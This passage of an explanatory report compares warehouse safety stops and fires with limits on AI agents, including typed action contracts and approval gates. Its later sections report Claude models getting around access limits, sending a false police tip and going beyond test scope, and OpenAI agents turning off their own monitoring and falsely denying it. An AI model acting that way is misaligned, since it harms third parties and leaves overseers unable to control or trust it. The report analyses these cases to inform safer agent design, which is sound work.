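If one stop halts 500 robots for three minutes, the warehouse loses 25 robot-hours, and managers will want quicker restarts. Dividing the floor into ten zones that stop separately cuts the loss to 2.5 robot-hours, and the person who approves the restart has only a tenth of the floor to check.

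A controller that never puts two robots in one cell can still bring them to a standstill. Suppose four robots fill a two-by-two block and each needs to move clockwise into the next cell. Every cell is taken, so all four wait indefinitely. Each cell was free when the controller assigned it, so checking cells one at a time could not have prevented this. The controller needed to consider all four routes together and keep the fourth robot out until another had left.

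### Why the stop is separate from the planning

The main international standard for driverless trucks is ISO 3691-4, last updated in 2023. According to the American standards body ANSI, a truck's brakes should work when power is interrupted and come on automatically if the truck loses control of its speed or steering. They should also be able to stop the truck within the range at which it detects people.

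That range depends on the stopping distance, which is

vt + v²/(2a)

where v is the truck's speed, t the delay before the brakes act and a the deceleration. At 2 metres per second, with a delay of half a second and a deceleration of 1 m/s², the truck stops in 1 + 2 = 3 metres. A scanner that detects people 4 metres ahead is good enough. If a wet floor halves the deceleration, the truck needs 5 metres and may hit someone, even though the scanner and the brakes both work as designed. The summary of the standard from Austrian Standards warns that the condition of the operating zone has a significant effect on safety.

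The standard also sets performance levels for functions such as braking and detecting people, according to Pilz, a company that sells safety equipment (*Updated edition of ISO 3691-4 published*, 2023). A performance level limits how often a safety function may fail dangerously. Level d, the second strictest of five, means less than one such failure per million hours. A fleet of 500 trucks that each run 8,000 hours a year could therefore have up to four such failures a year, though a failure injures someone only if a person is in the way.

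For industrial robots such as welding arms, the corresponding standard is ISO 10218. It distinguishes an emergency stop, which a person triggers and a person must reset, from a protective stop, which safety equipment can trigger. A protective stop may reset automatically in some designs, so restarting does not always require a person.

Engineers keep the stop function separate from the planning software partly because this makes the stop function easier to test. Companies often change planning software to make it faster, and if the same program also stopped the robots, every change could affect the stop function. A small separate system can stay unchanged after engineers test it.

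Separating the planner from the stop also makes it less likely that both will fail together. Suppose the planner sends a robot towards a person once in 10,000 encounters, and the stop fails once in 10,000 attempts. If the two failures are independent, a robot hits someone once in 100 million encounters. But if 1% of the planner's errors also disable the stop, perhaps because both use the same camera, the rate is one in a million, a hundred times higher. The title of EHS Today's *Why AI Should Never be Responsible for Warehouse Safety* (2026) states the conclusion of this argument.

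ISO 3691-4 has two exclusions that matter for the fires described below. It does not apply to trucks guided solely by rails or other mechanical means, so it may not cover robots that run on tracks above a storage grid. It also sets no requirements for power sources, such as batteries.

### Andover, February 2019

The British online grocer Ocado had a warehouse at Andover in Hampshire where robots travelled on top of two storage grids and lifted out groceries. Each grid was about 120 metres long, 80 metres wide and 6 metres high, and its designers did not intend people to enter it, according to Hampshire Fire and Rescue Authority's *OCADO FIRE CONTRIBUTORY FACTORS* (2019). That report, from July, gives the number of robots as over 500, but the authority's *PRESENTATION* (2019), from September, gives it as over 1,000.

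The July report used Ocado's own camera footage to reconstruct the first hour of the fire on 5 February:

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 01:41 | An electrical arc ignites a robot while it is charging. The smoke detection system, which samples the air, does not detect the fire |
| 02:15 | An engineer sees the fire. Staff try to put it out themselves |
| 02:26 | The sprinklers start |
| After 02:26 | Staff turn the sprinklers off for five minutes, then on again |
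| About 02:45 | Staff call the fire service |

A fault in the charging unit set fire to the robot's plastic lid, according to the BBC's *Ocado warehouse fire in Andover started by electrical fault*. Because the robot was charging, no decision about whether to let it move into a cell could have prevented the fire. Staff also could not tell whether the detector had failed or the building was safe, much as at the Boston hospital that lost its vaccines.

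Turning off the sprinklers was like authorising a restart, because staff removed a protection before they knew that the danger had passed. The fire service does not explain in its reports why they did this. They may have believed the fire was out, since they turned the water back on once they had established that it was still burning. The fire was deep inside a tightly packed grid that nobody could enter, so staff were poorly placed to judge. If only the fire service had been allowed to order the sprinklers off, staff would not have made that decision and would have had to call the fire service sooner.

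It is hard to say how much those five minutes mattered. The July report says the fire grew significantly during them and treats the switch-off as an important reason the sprinklers failed. But the fire had already burned for 45 minutes before any water came on. The report was also meant to reassure members of the fire authority that their 2012 policy in favour of sprinklers was still sound, which created an incentive to emphasise the switch-off. The trade publication IFSEC Global asked why the air-sampling system had not detected the fire and why the sprinklers had not controlled it until firefighters came. The first question still has no public answer. The Building Research Establishment, a British research organisation, separately examined the building's performance for the government, but its findings do not appear to be public.

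Several hundred firefighters and support staff worked at the site over four days, and nearby residents had to leave their homes. The building was a total loss. The September report concludes that the fire crews could not have prevented this, given how the fire had developed. That conclusion does not settle whether a call at 02:15 would have saved the warehouse.

Ocado put the cost of the fire at £100 million and planned to cut 400 jobs, according to the BBC's *Andover Ocado warehouse fire*. It removed the plastic lids from its robots and added smoke detectors. Logistics Manager reported that the faulty charger was a first-generation model used only at Andover, and that Ocado would add heat sensors to the room-temperature grid. The fire had started at the edge of that grid, and only the chilled grid already had heat sensors. Ocado kept the basic design when it rebuilt. The new warehouse has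 hundreds of robots on a grid and can handle up to 59,000 deliveries a week, compared with 30,000 orders at the old one, according to the BBC's *Ocado warehouse fire*.

### Erith, July 2021

The next fire started on 16 July 2021, when three moving robots collided on the grid at Ocado's warehouse in Erith, south-east London, according to Ocado Group's *Statement regarding incident at Erith Customer Fulfilment Centre* (2021). Someone called the fire brigade at 12:42. London Fire Brigade's *Warehouse fire* (2021) reports that about 800 staff had left the building by the time firefighters arrived and that nobody was hurt. Fifteen fire engines and around 100 firefighters attended.

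Ocado says that the sprinklers worked and that the fire damaged less than 1% of the grid. It credits its fire precautions, many of which it introduced after a safety review in 2019. Even so, firefighters needed more than thirteen and a half hours to bring this small fire under control, until 02:17 on the morning after it started. The warehouse was operating again on 18 July, but The Grocer reported that Ocado had to cancel or divert thousands of orders.

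The much better outcome suggests that the company had learned from Andover, but the comparison is imperfect because the Andover fire started in the middle of the night and the second started at midday, with hundreds of people in the building. Ocado did not say in its statement when the robots collided, so outsiders cannot compare the delay before the emergency call with the hour-long delay at Andover.

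No full investigation of the Erith fire appears to be public, and Ocado's statement doesn't explain why the robots collided or how the collision started a fire. The controller may have given one cell to two robots. Or a robot may have slid past its cell, or broken down and reported the wrong position, so that the controller sent others into it. In that last case, every permission would have been correct according to the controller's records.

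Even a low error rate could have led to regular collisions. If 500 robots each enter a new cell every two seconds, the controller grants 900,000 moves an hour. At one collision per billion moves, the warehouse would have one about every 46 days. Most collisions would presumably cause only dents and delay, but the operator could not count on that.

### Incheon, July 2026

A much larger fire broke out on 18 July 2026 at the online retailer Coupang's warehouse in Incheon, South Korea. It began on the sixth floor, one floor above hundreds of battery-powered robots. *Factory automation, lithium batteries present new fire safety challenges* (Lee, 2026) reports that fire crews prioritized keeping the flames away from the robots. The crews estimated that the robots' batteries had about the same total capacity as the batteries of 20 electric cars. They brought the fire under initial control after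 about 61 hours, before it had spread significantly to the robots' floor.

The sprinklers and fire shutters operated early in the fire but did not stop it spreading, according to Edaily's *인천 쿠팡센터, 스프링클러·방화셔터 작동했지만 연소 확대 못막아* (2026). The warehouse predated the 2024 rules requiring new warehouses to have more powerful sprinklers and store more water. So even if the Andover staff had left their sprinklers on, the water might not have been enough.

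South Korean authorities investigated more openly than anyone did at Erith. Seoul Shinmun's *쿠팡 32물류센터 화재 합동감식…화재원인 추정 배터리 등 수거* (2026) reports that ten agencies examined the sixth floor on 28 July and collected household goods containing batteries. In October, investigators concluded that the fire had probably started with thermal runaway, in which a damaged or overheated lithium-ion battery heats itself further in a chain reaction, but the evidence was too badly burnt to establish the exact cause. Investigators found no violations involving fire equipment, and police closed the case without finding arson or criminal negligence, according to Seoul Shinmun's *109시간 불·1140억 피해…‘쿠팡 화재’ 배터리 발화 추정* (2026). The fire lasted 109 hours and caused 114 billion won of damage.

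None of these findings attributes fault to the robots, but the case is relevant here because the robots were a hazard to the firefighters even when they weren't moving. A traffic controller can halt a whole fleet instantly, but the batteries stay charged. Lee Duck-hwan, a chemistry professor, told the Korea Times that a battery is more likely to catch fire the fuller it is. Keeping robots at a lower charge would therefore make them safer to leave standing, but they would have to recharge more often, and the Andover fire started at a charger.

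People disagree about how much the robots added to the danger. Lee Young-ju, a fire safety professor, pointed out that the warehouse held far more combustible goods than batteries, and doubted that the batteries would have made the fire much worse. He is probably right about the total heat, but the crews also had to worry about batteries reigniting after they had put the flames out, and comparing quantities doesn't account for that risk.

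### Injuries at Amazon's warehouses

Fires are rare, and people who work beside the robots are much more likely to suffer ordinary injuries. Gordon Burtch, Brad Greenwood and Kiron Ravindran compared injuries at more than 140 of Amazon's robotic and traditional warehouses in the US from 2016 to 2020, according to Such Science's *Warehouse Robots Cut Serious Injuries but Drive up Minor Ones, Study Finds*.

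Severe injuries such as broken bones, which caused employees to miss work, were 40% lower at the robotic warehouses. But non-severe injuries such as sprains and repetitive strain, which often led to lighter duties but no missed work, were 77% higher. This increase was especially sharp around the Prime Day sale and the winter holidays, according to *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025), an account from Greenwood's own university, George Mason.

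Whether robots increase the total number of injuries depends on the mix. If a traditional warehouse has S severe injuries and N non-severe ones, the change is

0.77N − 0.40S

which is positive when N is more than about 0.52S. The total therefore rises if the traditional warehouse has more than roughly one non-severe injury for every two severe ones.

Amazon says that in 2022 its robotic sites had lower rates than its other sites, both for injuries that led to lost working time and for all recordable injuries. The first claim agrees with the study. The second, which covers severe and non-severe injuries together, fits the study's percentages only if traditional sites have nearly two severe injuries for every non-severe one. Conditions may also have changed after 2020, when the study's data end.

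Journalists at Reveal, a publication of the Center for Investigative Reporting, found a much worse result. According to Engadget, they found that the rate of serious injuries from 2016 to 2019 was 50% higher at Amazon's robotic warehouses than at its other warehouses. At a robotic warehouse in Tracy, California, the rate nearly quadrupled in the four years after the robots arrived, Fortune (2019) reported. Amazon objected to comparisons with its rivals because it recorded injuries more aggressively than they did. That is a fair objection, but it doesn't explain the difference between Amazon's own warehouses unless the robotic ones kept stricter records.

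The disagreement may come partly from different definitions of a serious injury. If Reveal counted injuries that led to lighter duties as serious, many of its cases would be non-severe in the study, and a large increase in those injuries could outweigh the fall in broken bones. Amazon also chose which warehouses to automate, so robotic sites may differ from the others in size, goods or workload. The fall in severe injuries is better supported, because the study and the company agree on it.

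The extra strains are most likely due to the pace of work. Workers in traditional warehouses walk between shelves, while at robotic sites the machines do much of the walking and heavy lifting. The researchers also read thousands of online posts by Amazon workers. Some at robotic sites found the job less exhausting, but they also reported that managers expected them to pick more items, in some cases two to three times as many. People who post online may not be typical, but the rise in injuries during the busiest weeks also suggests that pace is the cause.

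Suppose a worker picks 100 items an hour in a traditional warehouse and 300 in a robotic one. Over a ten-hour shift, that is 3,000 reaches instead of 1,000. A traffic controller could deliver all 3,000 items without a robot touching anyone, and its records would show no problems. The harm comes from the total number of reaches, which a gate that checks one movement at a time doesn't measure. The vaccine label described earlier does track a total, adding up a vial's heat exposure until it reaches a limit. A warehouse could similarly count each worker's picks and move people to another task when they reach a limit. It would have to base that limit on injury records, since the robots could always deliver more.

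### Joint failures and safe stops

The first lesson to test is that many moves can each be permissible and still cause a failure in combination. The four stuck robots show that this is possible in principle, and the strain injuries probably show that it happens in practice. The Erith collision may be another example, but it can't count as evidence without a public explanation.

The lesson is difficult to test because the number of combinations grows quickly with the size of the fleet. A fleet of 500 robots contains 124,750 pairs and about 20.7 million groups of three. Three robots collided at Erith, and an engineer who tests every pair could still miss a fault that needs a third robot. Simulations can test many more combinations than trials on a real floor, but they can reveal only the kinds of breakdown that the engineer has included.

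The second lesson is that stopping is safe only if the stopped state is safe. When a truck is approaching a person, stopping is usually safe, which is why the standard requires the brakes to come on when the power fails. But a truck that stops in a fire doorway may keep the shutter from closing. Turning sprinklers off is also dangerous, and at Andover the staff could do it by hand.

A robot with an overheating battery presents a harder choice. Suppose it has a 2% chance of catching fire in the next ten minutes, and a fire in the middle of the grid would cost £10 million. Stopping it there has an expected cost of £200,000. It could instead drive for two minutes to a fireproof bay at the edge, where a fire would cost £50,000. If the risk is spread evenly over the ten minutes, the robot has a 0.4% chance of catching fire on the way and a 1.6% chance of catching fire in the bay. The expected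 cost is then £40,000 + £800 = £40,800, about a fifth of the cost of stopping.

A controller that may only approve a move or hold the robot until a person decides can't send a robot with a hot battery to the bay unless someone answers in time. Its designers could add one more permission, to send such a robot to that bay and nowhere else. This authority is still narrow, but it depends on a reliable temperature sensor and a clear route, and the controller must never let another robot park in the bay.

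## General-purpose AI agents given the same kind of limits

The traffic controller in a robotic warehouse can only grant a cell or refuse it. Permission to send hot batteries to a fireproof bay would give it a third option. UPS's customs agents have more freedom, but they handle only one kind of paperwork. A general-purpose agent, which can take many kinds of action to reach a goal, usually starts with far more permissions than the traffic controller. With a web browser and an employee's password, it can do nearly anything the employee could do on a screen, including things nobody thought to forbid.

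Designers can put a similar limit on a general-purpose agent by replacing its browser and password with a short list of actions. The agent may propose any action on the list, and a separate program then approves it, holds it for a person to review or rejects it.

### Typed actions

Sohail and Haider, whose design for business software came up in the first section, call each entry on the list a typed action contract. "Typed" means every input must be of a stated kind, such as a date or a whole number. The contract for creating a client has a name and description, a list of required inputs, a rule about which users may create clients, a check that the inputs make sense, and the code that creates the record. The model receives only the name, description and list of inputs.

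Before the model plans anything, the software lists the actions the current user may perform and shows the model only those. The list for an agent working for a junior employee may therefore omit the action that deletes a client. If the permission check for an action crashes, the software leaves that action out. An early version made the list only once, at the start of a session, and missed later changes of role, so the current version updates it whenever the user's role or workspace changes.

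When the model proposes an action, the software checks the user's permission again, looks for missing inputs and applies the same tests the application uses for entries made by people. The application's own code makes the change only after these checks.

Sensitive actions also need a person's approval. The software lists them, and the user can confirm them all, remove one or cancel everything. Each request is tied to one conversation, so a "yes" in a different chat can't approve it.

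### A purchase order above its limit

Sohail and Haider's application handles clients, tasks and invoices, but a firm could use the same parts for purchasing. Suppose the firm lets an agent place orders of up to £5,000 on its own, and the office manager asks for forty desk chairs from Harrow.

The agent proposes the action "create purchase order" and fills in the supplier, product code, quantity and delivery date. Two approved suppliers have Harrow in their names, so the purchasing system returns both and the agent asks the manager which one she means. The system confirms that she may order furniture, looks up the £180 price in the supplier's catalogue and multiplies it by 40. It calculates the total itself because the agent could misplace a decimal point, turning £7,200 into £720 and bringing the order under the limit.

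Since £7,200 is over the limit, the system saves the order and sends nothing to Harrow. A finance officer sees the chairs, the supplier, the price and the remaining budget, and decides whether to approve the order. Her approval covers only the saved order, so if the agent changes forty chairs to sixty, it needs a new approval. A furniture order can usually wait, so if she hasn't answered within three days, it lapses and the agent tells the manager. Clinics waiting for a report on a Pfizer shipment likewise held the shipment until the report arrived.

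The agent could also split the purchase into two orders of twenty chairs, each order costing £3,600, and neither would need approval. It might do this without intending to deceive anyone, because small orders go through faster. Trumpler and colleagues describe stages of increasing autonomy, in which an agent at first only carries out tasks, then also forms them, then breaks goals into parts, and finally interprets the goals. A limit on single orders applies only when the agent carries out a task, but the agent decides to split an order before then. The purchasing system can catch this by applying the limit to each supplier's total for the month, much as the vaccine label adds up heat. The second order would then bring the total to £7,200 and go to the finance officer.

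The firm can derive the £5,000 from the first section's threshold, p > c/(dL), by solving it for the loss:

L > c/(dp)

Suppose a review costs £20 and catches 80% of bad orders, one order in 200 is wrong, and a wrong order loses its full value. The firm should then require review for orders above £20/(0.8 × 0.005) = £5,000. If returning unwanted goods costs only a fifth of their price, the limit rises to £25,000. If wrong orders still lose their full value but the agent gets one in 50 wrong, the limit falls to £1,250. The firm needs to know the agent's error rate on small orders, which nobody reviews, so it should audit a random sample of them.

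### The experiment on typed action contracts

Sohail and Haider tested their system on 25 tasks in a copy of a working business application, isolated from live data. The tasks included requests the user had no right to make, requests with missing details, ambiguous names, jobs with several steps and routine work. They wrote down the correct outcome of each task beforehand. They used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, partly because it was less capable. They reasoned that if the system was safe even with a weak model, the safety must come from the design.

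Every task ran once with all checks on and once with three checks off. In the second version, the model saw every action regardless of the user's permissions, nothing checked its inputs before execution, and the software confirmed sensitive actions automatically. The application's own protections stayed on in both versions.

| | People (industry estimates) | All checks on | Three checks off |
|---|---|---|---|
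| Tasks completed | 25 of 25 | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Unsafe changes to records | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Tasks needing a person after the request | 25 | 8 | 0 |
| Average time per routine action | 81 seconds | about 6 seconds | about 4.5 seconds |

Nobody ran the manual version. Its times come from industry benchmarks, and its perfect score is an assumption, even though people also sometimes update the wrong record.

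Both unsafe changes affected the wrong client. In one test, a user asked the agent to update John's phone number when the workspace contained John Smith, John Doe and John Williams. With the checks on, the software listed all three and waited. With them off, the model updated the wrong John and reported success. The application accepted the change because the user was allowed to edit all three clients and the new number was correctly formatted.

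The application did catch other mistakes on its own. With the permission filter off, it refused all three forbidden requests that reached it. The checks still made errors easier to correct. When a user asked for a new client called Acme without giving contact details, the full system's error message listed the missing email address and phone number, and the model asked the user for them. The other version returned only a general failure message, and the model guessed the details twice before a third attempt succeeded. If the third set was also a guess, the client's record was wrong even though the task counted as complete.

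Sohail and Haider conclude that "more freedom did not produce more utility; it produced more failure." The version with fewer checks failed all four tasks with ambiguous names, all three with several steps, and one of the six routine tasks. The full system failed one ambiguous task and one with several steps. On the other 18 tasks, the version with fewer checks passed 17 and the full system passed all 18, so the finding depends almost entirely on the seven tasks with ambiguous names or several steps.

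The failures on tasks with several steps may have come from the timing of the actions rather than from too much freedom. One of these tasks was to create a client and then an invoice for that client. With automatic confirmation, the model sent all the actions in quick succession, and every such job failed. Sohail and Haider credit the human pause with making these jobs work. But if the invoice failed because the client didn't exist yet, making the software finish each step before starting the next would have fixed the problem without involving a person. If those three jobs had succeeded, the score would have been 20 against 23.

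"Freedom" is also a slightly misleading word for what changed, because both versions had the same six actions and the application enforced the same permissions in both. The experiment compared an agent that got useful error messages and pauses with one that didn't, so it doesn't show how a restricted agent compares with one that has a browser and a password. The supply-chain game that Trumpler and colleagues simulated had mixed results, which also suggests that the finding may not hold for other kinds of work.

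### Sample size and the authors' interest

The two versions had different outcomes on six tasks, and the full system won all six. If neither version were better, one of them would win all six about one time in 32. But the six tasks were of only three kinds, and tasks of the same kind tend to fail together. If each kind counts once, one version would win all three by chance one time in four. No unsafe changes occurred in 25 tasks, but the true rate on tasks like these could still be as high as about 11%.

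Sohail and Haider reply that some checks don't need repeated trials, because code that hides a forbidden action hides it every time. This is a fair point about permissions, but it doesn't apply to ambiguous names, where the full system asked for clarification in three of four cases. It doesn't fully apply to the check for missing inputs either, which stopped only two of the four incomplete requests, perhaps because the model had asked for the details in the other two before proposing anything. They also report that turning off each check increased only the kind of failure that check was meant to prevent. But they turned off all three together and left separate tests for later, so the experiment can't support that claim.

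The system's developers had a stake in the outcome. They built the system, chose the tasks and describe the product as a package that other companies could add to their software. They acknowledge that the tasks deliberately overrepresent the situations the system was built for. They also disclose that a badly written contract for updating clients caused five failures in a row during the evaluation, until someone corrected it. If the published scores come from after that correction, they measure a system that the developers had partly repaired using the test.

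The case for the design doesn't depend much on these scores. Even without an experiment, one can see that a program that hides the delete action from an agent is easier to trust than an instruction not to delete anything. But the scores are too uncertain for a company to predict how often its own agent will fail.

### Whether the agent asks when it should

In the test with three Johns, ordinary code detected the ambiguity because its search returned several matches. The contract also accepts a client's ID number instead of a name. If the model supplies the wrong John's number, the search returns only one record and the code detects no ambiguity. Unless a person has to confirm the change, only the model could catch the mistake before execution.

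*Think Before You Act* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that relies much more on the model's judgement. Before every consequential action, the agent consults a set of written rules, each covering the whole organisation, one workflow, one agent or one situation. The agent then decides in its own reasoning whether to proceed, correct its plan or escalate to a person. The paper draws on research into workplace compliance, which finds that people follow rules more reliably when they have internalised them than when someone merely enforces them. It concludes from case studies that including rules in the agent's reasoning produces more consistent compliance than outside enforcement.

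They also admit that a language model may reach different decisions about the same case on different occasions, doesn't internalise rules as people do, and can be manipulated through hidden instructions in a document. Small inconsistencies add up at scale. An agent that makes 2,000 consequential decisions a day and applies a rule correctly 99.9% of the time will break the rule about twice a day.

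An agent's reasoning can catch problems that no one wrote a rule for, such as an order of forty chairs for an office of six people. A designer can combine this reasoning with coded rules by letting the agent add escalations but never cancel one that the code requires.

Escalation is also hard to score with a single accuracy figure. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 tasks need a person's decision. An agent that never escalates makes the right choice in 950 cases, or 95%. Another agent escalates 45 of the 50, along with 95 tasks that didn't need it. It makes the right choice in only 900 cases, or 90%, even though it catches most of the tasks that need a person. A useful test has to report missed escalations and needless ones separately, like false releases and false holds at a border.

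### What an approval rate can reveal

When an agent does ask for approval, the person may click "yes" without reading the request. A high approval rate is weak evidence of this. If 1% of an agent's requests are bad, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of all requests, and someone who never reads them approves 100%.

The time people take to answer is more informative. Sohail and Haider's software records whether the user confirmed or cancelled a request and how long the answer took. If a finance officer approves thirty complicated orders in a minute, she can't have read them. The company could also plant bad requests that cannot take effect. If a reviewer stops 40 out of 50, the company can estimate that she catches about 80% of such requests, with a standard error of about 6 percentage points.

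A long run of approvals may also mean that the agent asks too often. If the company carefully audits 2,000 approved requests of one kind and finds nothing wrong, it can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.15% of such requests are bad. It could then let the agent do that kind of work alone, which would leave reviewers more time for other requests.

### Claude's actions on real websites

Some agents with broader tools have worked around restrictions instead of stopping. On 9 October 2026, the AI company Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which describes four kinds of unintended action by its Claude models. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form that it shouldn't have, obtained data that was behind an access restriction or a fee, and got around limits in its own tool for fetching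 web pages. Anthropic found that Claude had worked around a restriction in most cases. Some of the websites involved belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies.

Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that this happened on 18 July, when the model's task was to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. According to Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), the model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description in the area" but left the name and contact fields blank.

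When its task is that broad, an agent may be able to submit any form on the internet. A typed list of actions would separate reading a page from submitting a form. If submitting a form required approval, the agent would have had to show someone the tip before sending it.

Anthropic considers the real-world effects of these cases minimal. It notified the agencies and briefed the White House. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company also cut live web access for its internal evaluations. This removes the opportunity for similar cases in those tests without requiring the model to behave better, but it doesn't protect customers whose agents need the web.

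### Earlier incidents in security tests

Anthropic rated those cases much less severe than four others in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the same outside partner built all four tests. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the open internet. As is normal in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic's released products have.

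The mistake explains part of what happened, since an agent that believes it is in a simulation has less reason to hold back. It can't explain the results of another test, in which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access and asked it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs (21%), the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 11% to 35%. This was a hacking task with the safeguards off, so the rate can't predict how often a purchasing agent would exceed its authority. But the internet connection worked as planned, and the limit that failed was only the intended scope of the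 task, which nothing enforced.

Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' work for further cases. An automated scan picked out the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, about 1.9% of the total, and Claude reviewed those. Human reviewers spending one minute on each would have needed more than 150,000 hours. The search found the four known incidents and no others as severe. This is fairly reassuring, though a model from the same family as the one under investigation may overlook the same things. An earlier search of 141,000 records had missed one of the four incidents because it left out the records that contained it.

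Anthropic also limits the agent with a classifier, described in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that looks for attempts to escape or aggressively probe a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it detects one, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This is close to approve-or-escalate authority. The main difference from a typed list is that the classifier allows an action nobody anticipated unless it recognises the action as dangerous, while a typed list leaves such an action out. The British border software likewise let through German products that weren't yet on the banned list.

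Anthropic also paused some model training after the incidents. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that teams Anthropic had reassigned had to meet security criteria before returning to their previous work.

### OpenAI's agents and their monitors

In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which its own coding agents weakened the systems that monitored them. One agent turned off automatic alerts to the security team while repairing a testing system. It treated an earlier instruction not to send messages while searching the company's chat history as a reason to do so. Another agent was moving a program and removed its monitoring to match another version of the code, then falsely told the user that it hadn't. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that both agents had considered whether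 to keep the safeguards.

The OpenAI cases raise a doubt about the approach of Bandara and colleagues. The agents reasoned before acting and still concluded that a routine instruction allowed them to weaken their monitoring. The cases don't test the approach directly, because nothing indicates that the agents had a structured set of rules to consult, but they do show that reasoning before acting is not enough by itself.

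The models were GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026). OpenAI had also seen several other cases of agents starting software with monitoring switched off. It suggested that the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence, in which agents try too hard to finish the job. But it said it had no satisfying explanation and had not ruled out a tendency to evade monitoring.

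The security team gets no alert in either case, but the remedy depends on the cause. An overzealous agent may stop if its instructions state plainly that monitoring must stay on, while an agent that tends to evade monitoring may look for another way to turn it off. A designer who doesn't know the cause can protect against both by keeping the monitor outside the code that the agent may edit. Given the false denial, reviewers should also check the code itself rather than rely on the agent's account of its changes.

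OpenAI is working to make monitoring harder for its models to disable, and is developing tests of whether they tend to evade it. In September it also introduced a procedure for disclosing such behaviour, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports on cases from the previous six months. Disclosures like these show what agents can do, but to estimate how often they do it, outsiders would also need to know how many tasks the agents carried out with access to the monitoring code, and in how many of those they did not tamper with it.

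## Whether lessons from narrow gates carry over to general-purpose agents

Nobody has published good figures on how often general-purpose agents get around their limits, so people who want to control them like parcels or warehouse robots have to rely partly on argument. They say designers can split broad work into narrow decisions, enforce the limits outside the model, and give an agent more authority as it builds a good record.

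### The case for transfer

The best evidence that work can be split this way is *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025). Most of the team work for the AI lab of Cognizant, an IT services company. They had a small language model, GPT-4.1-mini, solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player moves one disk at a time between three pegs and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves, and the team counted any wrong move as failure.

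Each call to the model produced one move. The model saw only the positions of the disks, the previous move and a fixed strategy. The system discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted, which often came from confused reasoning, and kept asking until one answer was three votes ahead of any other. If a single answer is right with probability p and has one wrong rival, the right answer wins by a margin of k votes with probability

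1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

If a model makes one error in every 1,000 answers, a three-vote margin cuts the error rate to about one in a billion, which gives a 99.9% chance of a flawless solution. Without voting, the same model would have a 37% chance of getting through the first 1,000 moves without an error. The actual system made every move correctly.

Meyerson and colleagues argue that narrow steps are also safer, because people can isolate and audit each one, and the model taking it has little information and can affect very little. But they gave the model the strategy in advance, and every move had one right answer. Few jobs at a freight company are like that. Voting also checks only whether each step follows the plan, so the system could carry out a harmful plan without making an error.

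Limits enforced outside the model, such as the typed actions in the previous section, still apply if a malicious document misleads the agent. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) distinguishes instructions, which only make a forbidden action less likely, from controls that every action must pass through. It proposes an engine that checks each action before it happens and allows it, pauses it (for example, to ask a person) or blocks it. The paper reports no experiments, and Kaptein and Khan are affiliated with Kyvvu, a company developing such an engine.

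In an interview with Hamblin in *Graduated Autonomy for Supply Chain AI*, Eugene Amigud of the supply chain software company Infios uses the term "graduated autonomy" for widening software's authority step by step. At first the software only recommends rerouting a shipment in bad weather, and the user approves every decision. Later it might handle all projected delays of up to 48 hours and refer longer ones to a person. In the final stage it decides for itself which delays to report. This approach fits the view of Feng and colleagues that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability.

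### Agents that can act on their gate

An agent may be able to rewrite the gate that checks it, which a parcel cannot do. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) points out that people set guardrails within a limited scope, while an agent can keep creating new processes outside that scope or might override a guardrail. In the paper, "fully autonomous" means that a system writes and runs its own code beyond predefined constraints. A parcel gate fits the second of the paper's five levels of autonomy, the "router", where a model chooses which of two human-written paths a program takes.

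They base their argument on a review of products and earlier research, and they favour semi-autonomous systems that keep some human control. They therefore object to the full autonomy that graduated autonomy might lead to, but could accept its early stages.

The best reply is to run the check on a separate system that the agent can't alter. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that this works only if every action goes through the check. An agent that can run code might write a script that contacts the email server directly. To prevent this, the company has to stop the agent from running code or confine the agent to a sealed-off environment, and may lose some of the work it wanted the agent for.

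The separate system can also fail. Kaptein and colleagues want agents to stop when it does, at least where regulators require guarantees. If it were down 0.1% of the time, every agent in the company would be idle for nearly nine hours a year. Managers would be tempted to let the agents continue unchecked, much as British border software released lorries when officers ran out of time.

Even a well-designed barrier may not stop an agent that obeys each rule while planning its way around them. In March 2026, Kaptein and colleagues thought it reasonable to assume that current agents don't do this, but they called the assumption fragile. The assumption looks weaker now that OpenAI's agents have switched off alerts and monitoring, although OpenAI has not established why.

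### Too many actions to list

A customs gate has only a few possible outcomes. An agent with 20 permitted tools can use them in 3.2 million sequences of five steps, and a single tool such as "send email" can send any text the agent writes. If the agent can also write code, there may be no limit to what it can do, so tests before deployment can cover only a tiny part of its behaviour.

Designers can limit a general-purpose agent to a list of permitted actions, as with typed actions. People can review 20 actions even if they can't review every sequence the agent could build from them. But then the agent can't deal with a situation nobody foresaw, such as a port strike, which is when a company most wants a general-purpose agent. Because the list works by making the agent more like a customs gate, it offers little reassurance about agents that remain general.

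### Harm from a series of acceptable steps

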